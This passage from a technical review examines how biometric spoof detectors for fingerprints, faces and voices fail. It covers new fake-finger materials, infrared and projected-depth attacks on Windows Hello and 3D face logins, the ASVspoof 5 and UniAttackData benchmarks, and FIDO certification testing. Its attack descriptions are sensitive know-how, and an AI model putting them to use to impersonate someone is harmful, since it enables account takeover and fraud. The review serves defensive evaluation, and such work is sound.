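To explain the differences, Chugh and Jain measured how the materials absorb light and classified them by elasticity and moisture. They also trained one network on all the materials and mapped how it represented them. Gelatin, Play-Doh, paper and silicone lay closest to genuine fingers on this map and were also the hardest to detect when left out of training. Silicone lay between genuine fingers and Dragon Skin, so a network that had learned to reject silicone rejected Dragon Skin too.

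This also makes the test easier for the detector than one with a completely new material. When Dragon Skin is left out, for example, the training data still contains silicone. Each of the twelve networks was also missing only one material, while a detector in use is missing an unknown number.

Grosz, Chugh and Jain (2020), in *Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, report that error rates can rise up to threefold on unseen materials and that performance drops similarly on a new scanner. They note that a developer can collect a few images from the scanner the product will use, but cannot collect samples of a material that nobody has tried yet. In a test where both the scanner and the materials were new, they used 100 genuine and 100 fake images from the new scanner to improve detection from 78.8% to 87.9%.

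More recently, *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (Fei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on a competition dataset in which the training and test fakes are made of different materials. With the threshold set to reject 1% of genuine fingers, the detector caught 88.9% of the fakes, compared with 87.1% for the best earlier method that could be compared on this measure and 21.7% for a standard image network. These results are not comparable with those from 2018, because the 2018 threshold rejected genuine fingers at only a fifth of this rate and the fakes were different.

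The new detector was still worse at catching fakes made from marks that people had left on phone screens, the kind of fake an attacker is more likely to have. It caught 86% of these on one scanner and 79% on the other, compared with 97% to 98% of fakes made with the finger owner's cooperation. When the test also used a scanner missing from the training data, overall detection fell to 68% for one scanner and 72% for the other.

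### An unfamiliar material and a worst-case search

A fake finger made of a new material and a computed perturbation can both exploit a detector's reliance on features that happened to separate its training examples. Fei and colleagues found, for example, that an earlier detector based its decisions mostly on the parts of a print with clear ridges. When they gave it only the parts it normally neglected, it caught 4% of fakes. After they retrained the same network on just those parts, it caught 55%. The neglected parts contained usable evidence that the network had not learned to use in its first round of training.

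Face spoof detectors have a similar problem. Hu, Wang and Chang (2025) note in *Red Bleed* that networks trained only on the labels "live" and "spoof" often learn superficial cues, such as the edge of a screen. An attacker can avoid that cue by using a larger screen.

The two kinds of failure differ in how the fake depends on the detector. Let a(x) be 1 if the detector accepts an image x and 0 if it rejects it. Let Q be the range of images that a new material produces on a particular scanner, and let Φ be, as before, the set of images the attacker could produce. Then

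failure on the new material = average of a(x) over images drawn from Q

failure under a perfect search = largest value of a(x) over all x in Φ

Gelatin produces the same images whichever detector examines them, so the first quantity is an ordinary error rate. Some materials will fool the detector, and others, like Dragon Skin, will mostly fail to. The second quantity is 1 if any passing artefact exists, however rare, so it could be 1 even for a detector that caught 99% of the artefacts made from every known material.

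The difference also affects how long a fix keeps working. Adding gelatin to the training data largely solves the problem with gelatin, judging by the 97.2% with all materials. An attacker who searches for inputs that fool the detector can repeat the search after the detector is retrained, as Cao and colleagues did with their coloured light.

Developers can also widen the training data without waiting for a new material. Grosz and colleagues describe a method that transfers the texture of one known material to prints in another, creating synthetic fakes that resemble neither exactly. On a collection of twelve materials, it improved detection of unseen materials to 91.8%, compared with 75.2% in Chugh and Jain's first study. Like adversarial training, this method adds artificial examples, but it does not look for the ones that the current detector gets most wrong.

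Grosz et al. and Fei et al. also use "adversarial" training, in the sense of generative adversarial networks, to remove unwanted information. Grosz et al. train a second network to identify the scanner from the detector's internal features, while the detector learns features that make this difficult.

### Infrared and depth cameras

An ordinary print or screen fails against an added sensor because it doesn't produce the signal a real person would. An attacker may be able to supply that signal without knowing anything about the classifier that processes it.

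Windows Hello, the login system in Microsoft's Windows, recognises faces with a near-infrared camera. *Biometricks* describes how Matthias Deeg and Philipp Buchegger of the German security firm SySS got past it in 2017 with a special paper print of the user's face, made from a near-infrared picture. They tested the print on a Dell laptop with a plug-in infrared camera and a Microsoft Surface Pro 4 (Deeg, 2018). According to SecurityWeek, it worked even with the "enhanced anti-spoofing" setting turned on.

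Hu and colleagues later spent less than $400 converting an ordinary LCD screen to show infrared video, which designers of infrared logins had assumed no screen could do. They played back infrared recordings of 22 volunteers, and Windows Hello accepted all of them on camera modules from three suppliers.

An infrared recording of the victim is harder to get than a photo from social media, so the team trained a network to turn colour pictures into infrared ones. Videos made this way succeeded 97.9% of the time. But the network needed at least one matching pair of colour and infrared pictures of the victim, so a social media photo alone would not have been enough.

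The replay failed when the team turned on enhanced anti-spoofing, which also uses the colour camera. That setting makes logins slower and less reliable in poor light, and users must leave the colour camera's privacy shutter open. Microsoft released a patch for the vulnerability in April 2025. The 2017 print had reportedly beaten the same setting, but on older versions of Windows, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

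CyberArk's *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* describes another attack on Windows Hello that used infrared pictures. A custom USB device imitated a camera and sent the computer infrared frames of the user. This was an injection attack, which bypassed the real camera instead of fooling it. The Record (2021) reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2021.

One common type of depth camera infers depth from a pattern of light that an attacker can imitate. A structured-light camera projects thousands of infrared dots and measures how far each has shifted from its position on a flat surface at a known distance. It calculates the distance as

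d = d₀F / (F − d₀s)

where s is the dot's shift, d₀ is the known distance, and F is a constant that depends on the camera's construction. In an invented example with d₀ = 1,000 mm and F = 45,000, a shift of 5 pixels one way gives 1,125 mm, and the same shift the other way gives 900 mm.

The calculation assumes that the surface caused the shift. In *DepthFake*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues violated this assumption with their own projector. They estimated the depth of the victim's face from a single ordinary photo and projected already shifted dots onto a flat print, so the camera calculated the relief of a face. In the toy detector, this would remove the 0.5 that the depth sensor adds to the score of anything flat. The attacker needs a camera of the same model to copy its dot pattern, but needs no feedback from the target system.

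They tested three commercial liveness systems with 50 faces, ten from volunteers and the rest from public databases. When the systems checked only depth, they accepted 79.4% of frames on average. When they checked both depth and colour, the average was 59.4% according to the paper's abstract but 57.4% according to its detailed results. The lower figure fits the average of the three systems' rates. All these rates are per frame and cover only the liveness check.

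In the demonstration *Spoofing 3D Face Authentication with A Single Photo*, one of the three systems rejects the plain photo, which serves as a control, but accepts the attack with the projected dots. Wu and colleagues recommend that camera makers randomise the dot pattern, which would make it much harder to match with a projection prepared in advance.

### Trial and error as a search

DepthFake uses feedback from the target system for the colour part of its attack but not for the depth part. Starting from a printed photo that the system rejects, the attacker's software adds a small white patch to one part of the face, reads the system's liveness score, and keeps the patch only if the score rises. It then moves to the next part. The patches are white because a printer leaves white areas without ink, which makes the patches change less during recapture.

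This is an optimisation, although it uses no gradient. In principle the attacker could even estimate the gradient from scores alone. If L is the loss and x is the image, then for a small change h to value number i,

slope in direction i ≈ [L(x with value i raised by h) − L(x)] / h

Estimating the whole gradient once for an image with 37,632 values would take 37,633 scores, which is possible with files but impractical with prints. An attacker who adjusts an object by hand therefore needs one with only a few settings, such as the colour of a lamp or the brightness of a tablet. With one setting, the attacker can work out which way to adjust it from two scores.

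*Ghost Attack* describes an "optimal spoofing point", a brightness ratio high enough for the recogniser to match the victim but low enough for the spoof detector to classify the face as live. Its results for the spoof detector DeepPixBiS fit the second half of this trade-off, as DeepPixBiS accepted fewer frames when the reflection grew stronger. The experiment recorded a fixed series of reflection strengths and did not use a system's responses to choose the next one, so it did not search for this point. An attacker who stood at a door and adjusted the tablet until the door opened would be searching against both models at once.

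The attacker would also have less information than Wu and colleagues assume, since they let him read the liveness score. A phone usually reports only whether the login succeeded. Until a print is accepted, he can't tell whether one failed print was better than another, so he can do little more than try different ones.

Blind trials can still be worthwhile because an attacker can reuse a success. Suppose each type of paper has a 5% chance of being one that a certain detector reliably misses. An attacker who tests twenty types on his own device has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works, if the chances are independent. He can then use that paper on the victim's device and expect to need only one attempt.

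A research team that tries many prints and describes only the successful one has also searched for a print that works, and readers cannot tell from its published success rate how many prints failed first.

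## Competitions and datasets that mix both kinds of attack

Separate studies of attacks are hard to compare, but in a public competition every team faces the same attacks and scoring, which the organisers fix in advance. The organisers collect genuine samples and attacks, and test the teams on a part of the collection they keep secret. Recent voice and face competitions have included both ordinary fakes and adversarial attacks in the same test.

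### How ASVspoof 5 collected its attacks

The ASVspoof challenge, whose 2019 data many of the voice experiments used, first included adversarial attacks in its fifth edition. According to *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024), earlier editions used about 100 speakers recorded in an anechoic chamber, while the fifth used a public collection of more than 4,000 speakers recorded on many kinds of device.

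The organisers wanted fakes already tuned to get past a spoof detector. They split the speakers into three groups, and volunteers built speech generators from the recordings of group A. The organisers used the resulting fakes to train a speaker recogniser and three spoof detectors, which they called surrogates. Other volunteers then cloned voices from group B, submitted the clones to the surrogates, and adjusted their generators according to the scores. Finally, they used the tuned generators to clone voices from group C, producing the fakes for the competition's development and evaluation sets.

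The ASVspoof 5 evaluation set contains 16 kinds of attack. Nine are ordinary synthetic or converted speech. The other seven add a computed alteration to such speech. Three of them use Malafide, which targets the spoof detector, three use Malacopula, which targets the recogniser, and one uses both. *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (Rohdin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the adversarial attacks appear only in the evaluation set. No team could therefore train on the competition's own examples of them.

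In track 1, teams built only a spoof detector, meant for fake recordings posted on social media. In track 2, they built a complete system for telephone banking and similar services, which also had to verify the speaker. The organisers assumed that the fakes in track 2 enter the phone line without being played through the air, so they are injection attacks, not presentation attacks. Each track had a closed condition, which limited teams to specified training data, and an open condition, which also allowed other data and pre-trained networks. The organisers cut the silence from the start and end of every evaluation recording, which removed the cue that Kassis and Hengartner had exploited.

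### What the scores show

The main score for track 1 is a cost:

cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine recordings rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The factor 1.9 comes from assuming that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake costs ten times as much as rejecting a genuine recording, since 0.95 / (0.05 × 10) = 1.9. A detector that accepts everything has a cost of 1. Track 2 adds a term for strangers who speak in their own voices:

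cost = 1.58 × (genuine users rejected) + 0.16 × (strangers accepted) + 0.84 × (fakes accepted)

The table gives each system's cost at the best possible threshold. The organisers used RawNet2 and AASIST, the detectors from the *Malafide* experiments, as baselines. In track 2 they combined AASIST with their own recogniser.

| System | Track 1 EER | Track 1 cost | Track 2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser with no spoof detector | – | – | 0.69 |
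| RawNet2 | 36.0% | 0.83 | – |
| AASIST | 29.1% | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Best entry, closed condition | 8.6% | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Best entry, open condition | 2.6% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Adding AASIST to the recogniser barely lowered the cost, so it gave almost no protection against fakes in this test. Wang and colleagues suggest that the baselines did poorly because the recordings were noisier and the attacks more advanced. Another reason may be that the volunteers had tuned their attacks against detectors similar to the baselines. Two of the three surrogate detectors were also a RawNet2 and an AASIST, and the organisers trained them on fakes from the volunteers who supplied the competition's training set.

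The best open entries mostly used self-supervised networks such as wav2vec 2.0, but none of the surrogates did. This probably matters, because in the *Malafide* experiments only a filter computed against the self-supervised detector itself seriously degraded its performance. The 2.6% in the table therefore measures performance against attackers who had tuned their attacks on other kinds of detector.

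The costs in the table also depend on a threshold chosen after seeing the results, which a bank could not do. The organisers therefore calculated a second cost, using a threshold fixed in advance from the assumed costs. The best open entry in track 1 had a second cost of 1, the same as a detector that accepts everything. Its builders, like several other teams, had scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, and the fixed threshold was about −0.64, so every recording passed. Rescaling the scores would fix this, but to rescale them properly a bank would need recordings that resemble its future callers. The third-placed closed entry had a cost of 0.30 with either threshold.

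### Adversarial speech against ordinary synthetic speech

Each adversarial attack in ASVspoof 5 is an altered version of another attack in the database, so the organisers could compare the two directly. Wang and colleagues report per-attack results only for their recogniser. Its EER was 5% against impostors who were ordinary strangers and much higher against every kind of fake. The weakest of the 16 attacks, a voice conversion system, became more threatening after the organisers added Malacopula, which is designed to have that effect.

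The challenge summary pools the detectors' errors over all 16 attacks, so it does not show whether Malafide made the fakes harder to detect. Rohdin and colleagues' entries did much worse on the evaluation set than on the development set, which has no adversarial attacks. The EER of their closed detector rose from 12.2% to 23.3%, and that of their open combination from 3.0% to 9.3%. However, the evaluation set also has new generators and compressed audio, so the adversarial attacks may account for only part of the increase.

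Their analysis of the development set suggests that a generator's unfamiliarity greatly affects detection. Their detector separated fakes from genuine speech well when the generator shared components with those in the training data, but did badly on a generator that joins short pieces of real speech, which the training data lacked. The organisers reused that generator in the evaluation set, with a Malafide filter added.

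### What the face datasets contain

Researchers who work on faces use "digital attack" for almost anything done to an image file, including both deepfakes and adversarial perturbations. The table lists these two separately, using the counts in Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning*. The number of attack types is in brackets.

| Dataset | People | Physical attacks | Adversarial perturbations | Deepfakes and generated faces |
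|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrandFake | 96,817 | 128,112 (13) | 116,641 (6) | 202,921 (6) |
| UniAttackData | 1,800 | 5,400 (2) | 10,706 (6) | 10,800 (6) |
| UniAttackDataPlus | 2,875 | 55,950 (14) | 266,576 (16) | 356,571 (24) |

GrandFake came first and combines six existing collections. Most people appear in only one collection, so a detector may learn to tell the collections apart by faces, cameras or backgrounds instead of learning what an attack looks like. UniAttackData avoids this problem by including every type of attack for each of its 1,800 people. *DINO-VPT* (2026), which presents a newer detector, describes this consistency as the dataset's key feature.

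UniAttackDataPlus uses the same design on a larger scale. Its physical attacks are two kinds of print, three kinds of screen, six kinds of photo with holes cut for the eyes, nose or mouth, and masks made of transparent material, plaster or resin. Of the 24 types in the last column, 17 swap faces, edit features or animate a still picture, and seven use recent image generators to make new pictures of a person.

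None of these physical artefacts was optimised against a model. The dataset therefore has ordinary spoofs, perturbed files and deepfake files, but no patterned spectacles, perturbed prints or masks with an optimised shape. The missing attacks belong to both fields, and a detector with a low error on UniAttackDataPlus may never have been trained or tested on one.

In most experiments on spoof detectors, the attacker starts with a picture of a print or screen and alters it so that the detector accepts it as live. UniAttackData instead applies the perturbations to genuine faces, and the detector is supposed to reject the result. The toy detector, which computes v − 2n, would wrongly accept it. A genuine face with the pattern at n = 0.25 has v = 0 and scores −0.5, so it passes easily. To reject it, the developers would have to count the pattern as evidence of an attack, for example by computing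 v + 2n, which gives 0.5.

Such a file is useful to an impostor only if someone computed the perturbation against a face recogniser to make the impostor's face match the victim's template. Liu and colleagues name the 16 methods they used, including projected gradient descent, but not the model they attacked. If it was an ordinary image classifier, the files contain adversarial noise but would not help anyone log in as someone else.

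### Why the traces differ

Photographing a printed or on-screen face leaves traces of recapture. ICCV's *The 6th Face Anti-Spoofing Workshop* (2025) mentions colour distortion and moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when a camera photographs a screen's pixel grid. A deepfake file has no recapture traces, but editing can leave flaws such as a visible seam where the new face meets the old head. An adversarial perturbation leaves only small changes spread over the pixels.

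A detector that has learned one set of traces is unlikely to respond to another. UniAttackData therefore includes two tests in which teams train on one kind of attack, digital or physical, and test on the other. A 2024 competition used the dataset. *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2024) reports that 133 teams registered and 13 reached the final, where the organisers re-ran their code.

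The winning entry, *Joint Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection Via Simulating Spoofing Clues* (2024), imitated the missing kind of attack by adding simulated traces of physical and digital attacks to the training images. It also mapped which parts of each image the detector relied on. These were mostly areas with colour distortion or moiré in the test on physical attacks, and the edges of the face and distorted regions in the test on digital attacks. The areas differ so much that the network seems to have learned separate checks that share an output.

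### One network for both jobs

Most unified detectors adapt a large network already trained on general images. *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* (2025) goes further and uses one shared network, or backbone, for recognising faces and for detecting both kinds of attack. These tasks seem to conflict, because a recogniser has to disregard many of the differences that a spoof detector needs. The spoof detector branches off partway through the network, where it can presumably still use detail that the later layers discard. On a type of deepfake missing from its training data, the detector was right 72.36% of the time, which the paper describes as on a par with earlier methods.

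Other designs classify a picture by comparing it with text. CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, turns an image and a sentence into vectors that point in similar directions when the two belong together. If f is the vector for the picture, and w₁ and w₂ are the vectors for "a real face" and "a fake face", then

P(real) = exp(cos(f, w₁)/τ) / [exp(cos(f, w₁)/τ) + exp(cos(f, w₂)/τ)]

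where τ controls how sharply the result responds to small differences. With τ = 0.01 and cosines of 0.30 and 0.25, an invented example, P(real) is about 99%. The developers usually keep most of CLIP fixed and train the prompts, which are vectors that stand in for some of the words. Liu and colleagues arrange their prompts in a tree, with general ones near the top and one for each type of attack at the bottom, and let the network pick those that suit each picture.

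The phrase "a fake face" describes both resin masks and swapped faces poorly, so in *Unified Face Attack Detection via Fine-Grained Semantic Guidance*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained their detector with a separate text description for each of millions of attack images. To produce each description, an existing detector found the suspicious region, software compared its colour and sharpness with the same region of the genuine face, and a language model wrote up the result. The finished detector needs only the image.

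Jiang and colleagues trained their detector on attacks made with 10 methods and tested it on a sample of about 200,000 images spanning 30 methods. Its ACER was 12.3%, compared with 15.2% when it was trained with an older, vaguer set of descriptions and 15.9% for a similar network with no text at all. The detailed descriptions helped, but an average error of one in eight is high for a login system. Jiang and colleagues report only an overall figure, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from methods the detector had not seen in training, or how it would handle perturbations.

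### The entry with an ACER of 2.10%

The 2025 competition used UniAttackDataPlus and ranked teams by ACER on a hidden test set. The organisers' paper, *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025), reports that it drew 137 teams, 12 of which reached the final. *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (Balykin, Polevoda and colleagues, 2025) reports an ACER of 2.10% for its entry and places it among the top performers.

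The training data had 21,528 attack images but only 839 live ones. Balykin and colleagues used a face recogniser to find the most similar live image for each attack image, which would normally show the same person. They kept the pair only if the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9. Because each training batch contained both halves of every pair, the network could not succeed by memorising faces. They also varied the brightness, colour and compression of only the live images. A second term in the loss pulled the network's representations of live images together and pushed those of attacks away.

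The similarity filter changed the training data drastically, as the number of images in each category shows.

| Category | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbations | 12,121 | 7,373 |
| Deepfakes | 9,176 | 545 |
| Prints, screens and cut-out photos | 231 | 0 |

The finished detector had therefore been trained on no physical attacks, and 93% of its attack images were perturbed files. Whether its 2.10% ACER reflects its performance on physical attacks depends on the hidden test set. If that set had the same mix as the original training data, about 1% of its attacks were physical. Accepting them all would have added about one percentage point to the pooled APCER and half a point to ACER, so the detector could have missed every physical attack and still scored 2.10%.

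The competition may have used a different mix. Its training data has the same categories as one of the tests that Liu and colleagues define, in which the detector trains on flat spoofs, edited faces and perturbations and is then tested on three-dimensional masks and newly generated faces. Masks make up about 26% of the attacks in that test. An ACER of 2.10% means that APCER was at most 4.2%, so if the competition used the same mix, the detector accepted no more than about 16% of the masks, even if every attack it accepted was a mask. That would be an impressive result for a detector trained almost entirely on perturbed files. Reporting APCER separately for each type of attack, as the ISO/IEC standard requires, would show which reading is right.

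The method was also very sensitive to the similarity limit. On the validation data, ACER was 1.1% with a limit of 0.90, but 7.7% with 0.89 and 5.9% with 0.91. Such large differences suggest that chance affected how well each training run turned out, although the chosen detector also did well on the hidden test.

### The case for unified detection and the case against

Balykin and colleagues say that using separate detectors for the two kinds of attack adds complexity and delay. Their single detector is small enough to train in under an hour. Separate detectors can also reject more genuine users. If each of two detectors wrongly rejects 2% of them and the errors are independent, the pair rejects almost 4%. An operator also does not know which kind of attack will come next, and Liu and colleagues argue that training the two detectors in isolation leaves each more vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks.

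Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection*, argue that sharing one set of prompts makes training worse, because physical and digital attacks push the prompts' values in conflicting directions. They gave each kind of attack its own prompts within one network. On part of UniAttackDataPlus, their ACER was 28.1%, compared with 29.6% for the best earlier method they tested, although that method had a lower EER and higher accuracy. These results only weakly support separating the prompts. Both ACERs are also more than ten times the error that Balykin and colleagues report on data from the same source, though the two test sets may differ.

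Unified training also does not stop an attacker from injecting a genuine photograph of the victim, which the datasets label as live. Detecting the injection would require a separate check, such as one on where the image came from.

A more basic objection is that the adversarial files in a dataset are as fixed as a fake finger made of gelatin, since each was computed once, against one model. A detector can learn the traces that 16 methods leave and reject nearly all of their files, but this gives the operator little evidence of how it would handle an attacker who computes a new perturbation against it. In the toy example, an attacker who learned that the score was now v + 2n would drop the old pattern and search for another feature.

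ASVspoof 5 comes closer to a real contest because its volunteers adjusted their attacks after seeing how surrogate detectors scored them. But no one tuned attacks against the entries that the competition then ranked.

### A unified detector attacked directly

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MS-MFAD*, attacked their own detector with full access to it. They had trained Qwen-VL, an openly available model that takes pictures and text, to write out its reasoning about a face before giving a verdict. For comparison, they trained the same model on a much larger set of examples with short answers. They then ran projected gradient descent on each image to raise the probability of the answer "real". The table gives the share of images each version classified correctly. For the stronger attacks, it gives either the range or the final value.

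| Version | Test images | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Physical spoofs | 92.5% | 91.1% |
| Short answers | Physical spoofs | 99.0% | 88.5% |
| Written reasoning | Deepfakes | 82.3% | 75.0% to 75.4% |
| Short answers | Deepfakes | 99.9% | 79.3% |

The detector lost less accuracy under attack when it wrote out its reasoning, and the team concludes that written reasoning makes it more robust. On deepfakes, though, the version with short answers was still more accurate under attack. The abstract gives the loss as 3.2%, which matches neither of the losses in the results, 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

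The results at the largest perturbations are probably not a reliable measure of robustness. Yu and colleagues raised ε to 1, which on their scale lets the attacker set every pixel to any value. The attacker could then replace the deepfake with a photograph of a real person, so a properly working search for perturbations would get every fake accepted. But accuracy on deepfakes stayed at about 75%.

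One possible explanation is that the search was too weak. The attack raises the probability of the final answer, and may not have accounted for how a changed picture changes the reasoning that comes first. Another is that the accuracy includes genuine images, which an attack towards "real" does not harm. If three quarters of the test images were genuine, accuracy would remain at 75% even if the detector accepted every fake. On a third dataset, with forgeries unlike those in training, accuracy fell to about 50% for every version, which might also mean that the detector accepted every fake and half the test images were genuine. APCER at each value of ε would distinguish between these explanations.

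## Certification tests and attacks on deployed systems

Yu and colleagues could run projected gradient descent on their detector because they had built it. A bank that buys a spoof detector seldom has access to the model's internals, so it relies on an independent laboratory's tests of the finished product.

Laboratories measure the error rates defined in ISO/IEC's testing standard, and the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the thresholds a product must meet. The alliance, an industry body that promotes alternatives to passwords, certifies biometric components for devices such as phones and services that compare a customer's selfie with the photo on an identity document. In slides for the alliance, Schuckers (2025) gives the lack of certified biometric products as a reason for the certification programme and describes presentation attack detection as "still not a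 solved problem".

### Fourteen artefacts and fifteen people

The laboratory enrols 15 people and makes 14 types of artefact to imitate each person, 210 objects in all. It presents each object in ten transactions. A transaction ends when the system accepts or rejects the user, and may include several attempts. The laboratory tests each type of artefact in 150 transactions, for a total of 2,100 attacks.

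The product has to run as it would for customers, with its sensor, spoof detector and recogniser working together, so the test measures the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR). The vendor chooses the threshold and must use the same one to measure false accepts. If the system fails to capture a usable sample from a fake, the attack counts as failed.

| Certificate | Highest IAPAR for any one type | Attacks accepted out of 150 | Limit for all types together |
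|---|---|---|---|
| Device, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% | 22 | None |
| Device, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% | 10 | None |
| Remote face check | 7% | 10 | 4%, or 84 of 2,100 |

Because the limit applies to each type, a vendor can't make up for a weakness to paper masks by rejecting every printed photo. A looser draft of the rules from January 2018 required less than 20% for most types and allowed the others to reach almost 50%.

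A system can pass and still be weak against attacks on particular people. If gelatin copies of one volunteer's finger always get in and those of the other 14 never do, the system accepts 10 of 150 attacks, or 6.7%, and passes at the 7% level. It would get the same result if every copy succeeded 6.7% of the time. In that case, a thief who has five transactions before the phone asks for a PIN would get in about 29% of the time, if the transactions are independent. If only one volunteer is vulnerable, the thief would always succeed against that person but would get in only 6.7% of the time on average across all 15.

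Because the number of attacks is small, a system can also pass by luck. For false accepts and false rejects, FIDO requires the upper end of a confidence interval to meet the limit, but it compares the measured IAPAR directly with the pass mark. A system that accepts 10% of attacks with a given artefact in the long run would stay within the 7% limit for that artefact about one time in nine, again assuming independence. FIDO expects vendors to aim well below the limits because results vary from one test to the next.

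### Which artefacts the laboratory chooses

FIDO sorts artefacts by how hard they are to make. Someone without training can make a Level A artefact in a day with ordinary equipment. Examples are a printed photo, a photo on a phone screen, or a deepfake video made from one photo with an easily available tool and shown on a screen. Level B artefacts take up to a week and some proficiency, or a better source, such as a video of the victim. They include paper masks and fingers cast in gelatin or silicone. Level C artefacts include silicone masks, 3D-printed faces and more sophisticated deepfakes.

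The test requires six types of attack from Level A and eight from Level B. A phone that reliably unlocks for a flat photo, as many did in the Which? tests, would fail. A product can pass without being tested against a silicone mask. FIDO expects to move attacks between levels as knowledge of them spreads, and voice attacks may need to move soonest. Sophisticated synthesisers trained on long recordings are in Level C, while readily available ones that need only a short recording are already in Level B.

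Laboratories choose the artefacts, subject to FIDO's approval, and must tailor four of the Level B types to the technology in the product. They also have to send the vendor their recipes and materials well before the test. Sharing these makes results easier to compare and disputes easier to settle, but it gives the vendor time to train the detector on the same materials. Chugh and Jain's experiment showed how much such training can help with fingerprints. A certificate may therefore be a better guide to performance on familiar artefacts than on new ones.

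The mobile-device part of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2024) raised the recommended minimum number of artefact types from three to six and includes the FIDO requirements. Test reports under it must also record how difficult the artefacts were to make, how long they lasted and how much training the presenters had, so readers can judge how skilled an attacker the laboratory was imitating.

### The place of optimised artefacts

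FIDO's lists of example artefacts include none computed against a model, but its rules don't forbid them. FIDO counts any altered artefact, such as a print of an edited photo, as a new type, so a laboratory could propose a print with a computed pattern as one of its four tailored types.

Several other rules make this unlikely. FIDO describes the test as covering attacks that need minimal expertise, and attacks that need an expert belong in Level C, which is not required. FIDO also assumes that the attacker can buy and study the product but has only public knowledge of how it works, which excludes a white-box attacker. Artefacts should be roughly equivalent between laboratories, but a pattern computed for one product may not work on another. Sending the recipe to the vendor in advance would also let the vendor train its system on the pattern before the test.

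The vendor must supply the laboratory with software that takes stored samples and returns accept or reject. Under the FIDO procedure, the laboratory uses it only to measure false accepts, by comparing every volunteer with every other. If the software includes the spoof detector, a tester could also use it as an attacker would like to and, without making a single print, search for images that pass.

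A separate standard, ISO/IEC's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), applies the general method for evaluating the security of IT products to presentation attack detection. Evaluators using this method traditionally rate an attack by the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge it requires. An optimised artefact fits more easily into this method, because needing access to the model raises the attack's rating. FIDO based its levels on the same tradition but left out the score for inside knowledge.

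### Separate tests for injection

FIDO's device programme does not cover injection. For remote face checks, the vendor must document its protections against injected and replayed images, and the laboratory checks the documentation. FIDO says future versions may include penetration testing, in which the laboratory tries to break in.

FIDO's explanation relies on an ISO/IEC diagram that numbers the points where someone can attack a biometric system. A presentation attack occurs at point 1, the sensor. At point 2, the attacker changes or replaces the sample after capture. ISO/IEC leaves most attacks behind the sensor to general IT security evaluation, because replacing a picture in transit exploits the same kinds of weakness as altering a payment order, and security evaluators already know how to look for those.

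ISO/IEC makes an exception for attacks behind the sensor that exploit the behaviour of the biometric algorithm. An injected image with an adversarial perturbation seems to fit that exception, because encryption and access controls protect the channel but do not prevent the model's error once the image has arrived.

The division has become harder to maintain as more identity checks take place on the customer's phone, which a fraudster can control completely. FIDO notes that unpredictable challenges, such as a random phrase or colours flashed on the face in random order, can help here too.

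The European standards committee CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a specification for testing defences against injection, in November 2024. A laboratory tests the system with injected fakes and with genuine users. The specification covers only attacks at point 2 of its diagram, which appears to use the same numbering. It excludes presentation attacks, the strength of cryptographic hardware, and fakes that the system rejects only for poor quality.

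An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is also in preparation. A joint group of the committees for IT security and biometrics produced the first working draft, dated April 2025. According to the original ISO/IEC proposal, the standard will cover both enrolment and verification and give guidance on planning tests and reducing risk.

How a perturbation affects such a test depends on what the system checks. If it checks whether the video came from the phone's camera, perturbing a deepfake should not change the result. If it examines the picture for signs of editing, the perturbation could get a deepfake accepted that would otherwise be rejected, and a laboratory that injects only plain deepfakes would miss this.

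### "Real attackers don't compute gradients"

Laboratories have limited time, so they have good reason to leave out optimised artefacts if nobody uses them outside research. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from industry and academia made the general case in their 2023 paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, report that the team could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to craft a real-world attack. One of the 2023 paper's cases was the commercial phishing detector mentioned earlier, whose attackers relied on simple image edits.

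The finding is based on observed attacks, mostly outside biometrics, and it applies only to the use of gradients, not to searches by trial and error. The usual explanation is that an adversarial attack is rarely the easiest way to get what the attacker wants, as Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*.

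A simple calculation shows when that could change. Let F be the cost of developing an attack, N the number of successful logins over which the attacker spreads it, c the cost of one attempt and p its chance of success. Ignoring lockouts,

cost per successful login = F/N + c/p

Suppose a printed photo costs €1, needs no development and works half the time, so each successful login costs €2. A computed print costs €5,000 to develop and €1 to make, and works 80% of the time. Over 100 successful logins, the computed print costs €51.25 per login, so the attacker uses photos. If a better detector cuts the photo's success rate to 1%, each success with a photo costs €100 and the computed print becomes cheaper. Over only ten successful logins, though, the computed print would cost €501.25 per login, and photos would still be cheaper.

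Gradient attacks are therefore absent partly because defences are weak. As long as most phones unlock for a photo, we can learn little from their owners' experience about what thieves would do if photos stopped working. Better detectors might also push attackers towards silicone masks, injected deepfakes or tricking the customer into approving a payment, which may all be cheaper than a computed pattern.

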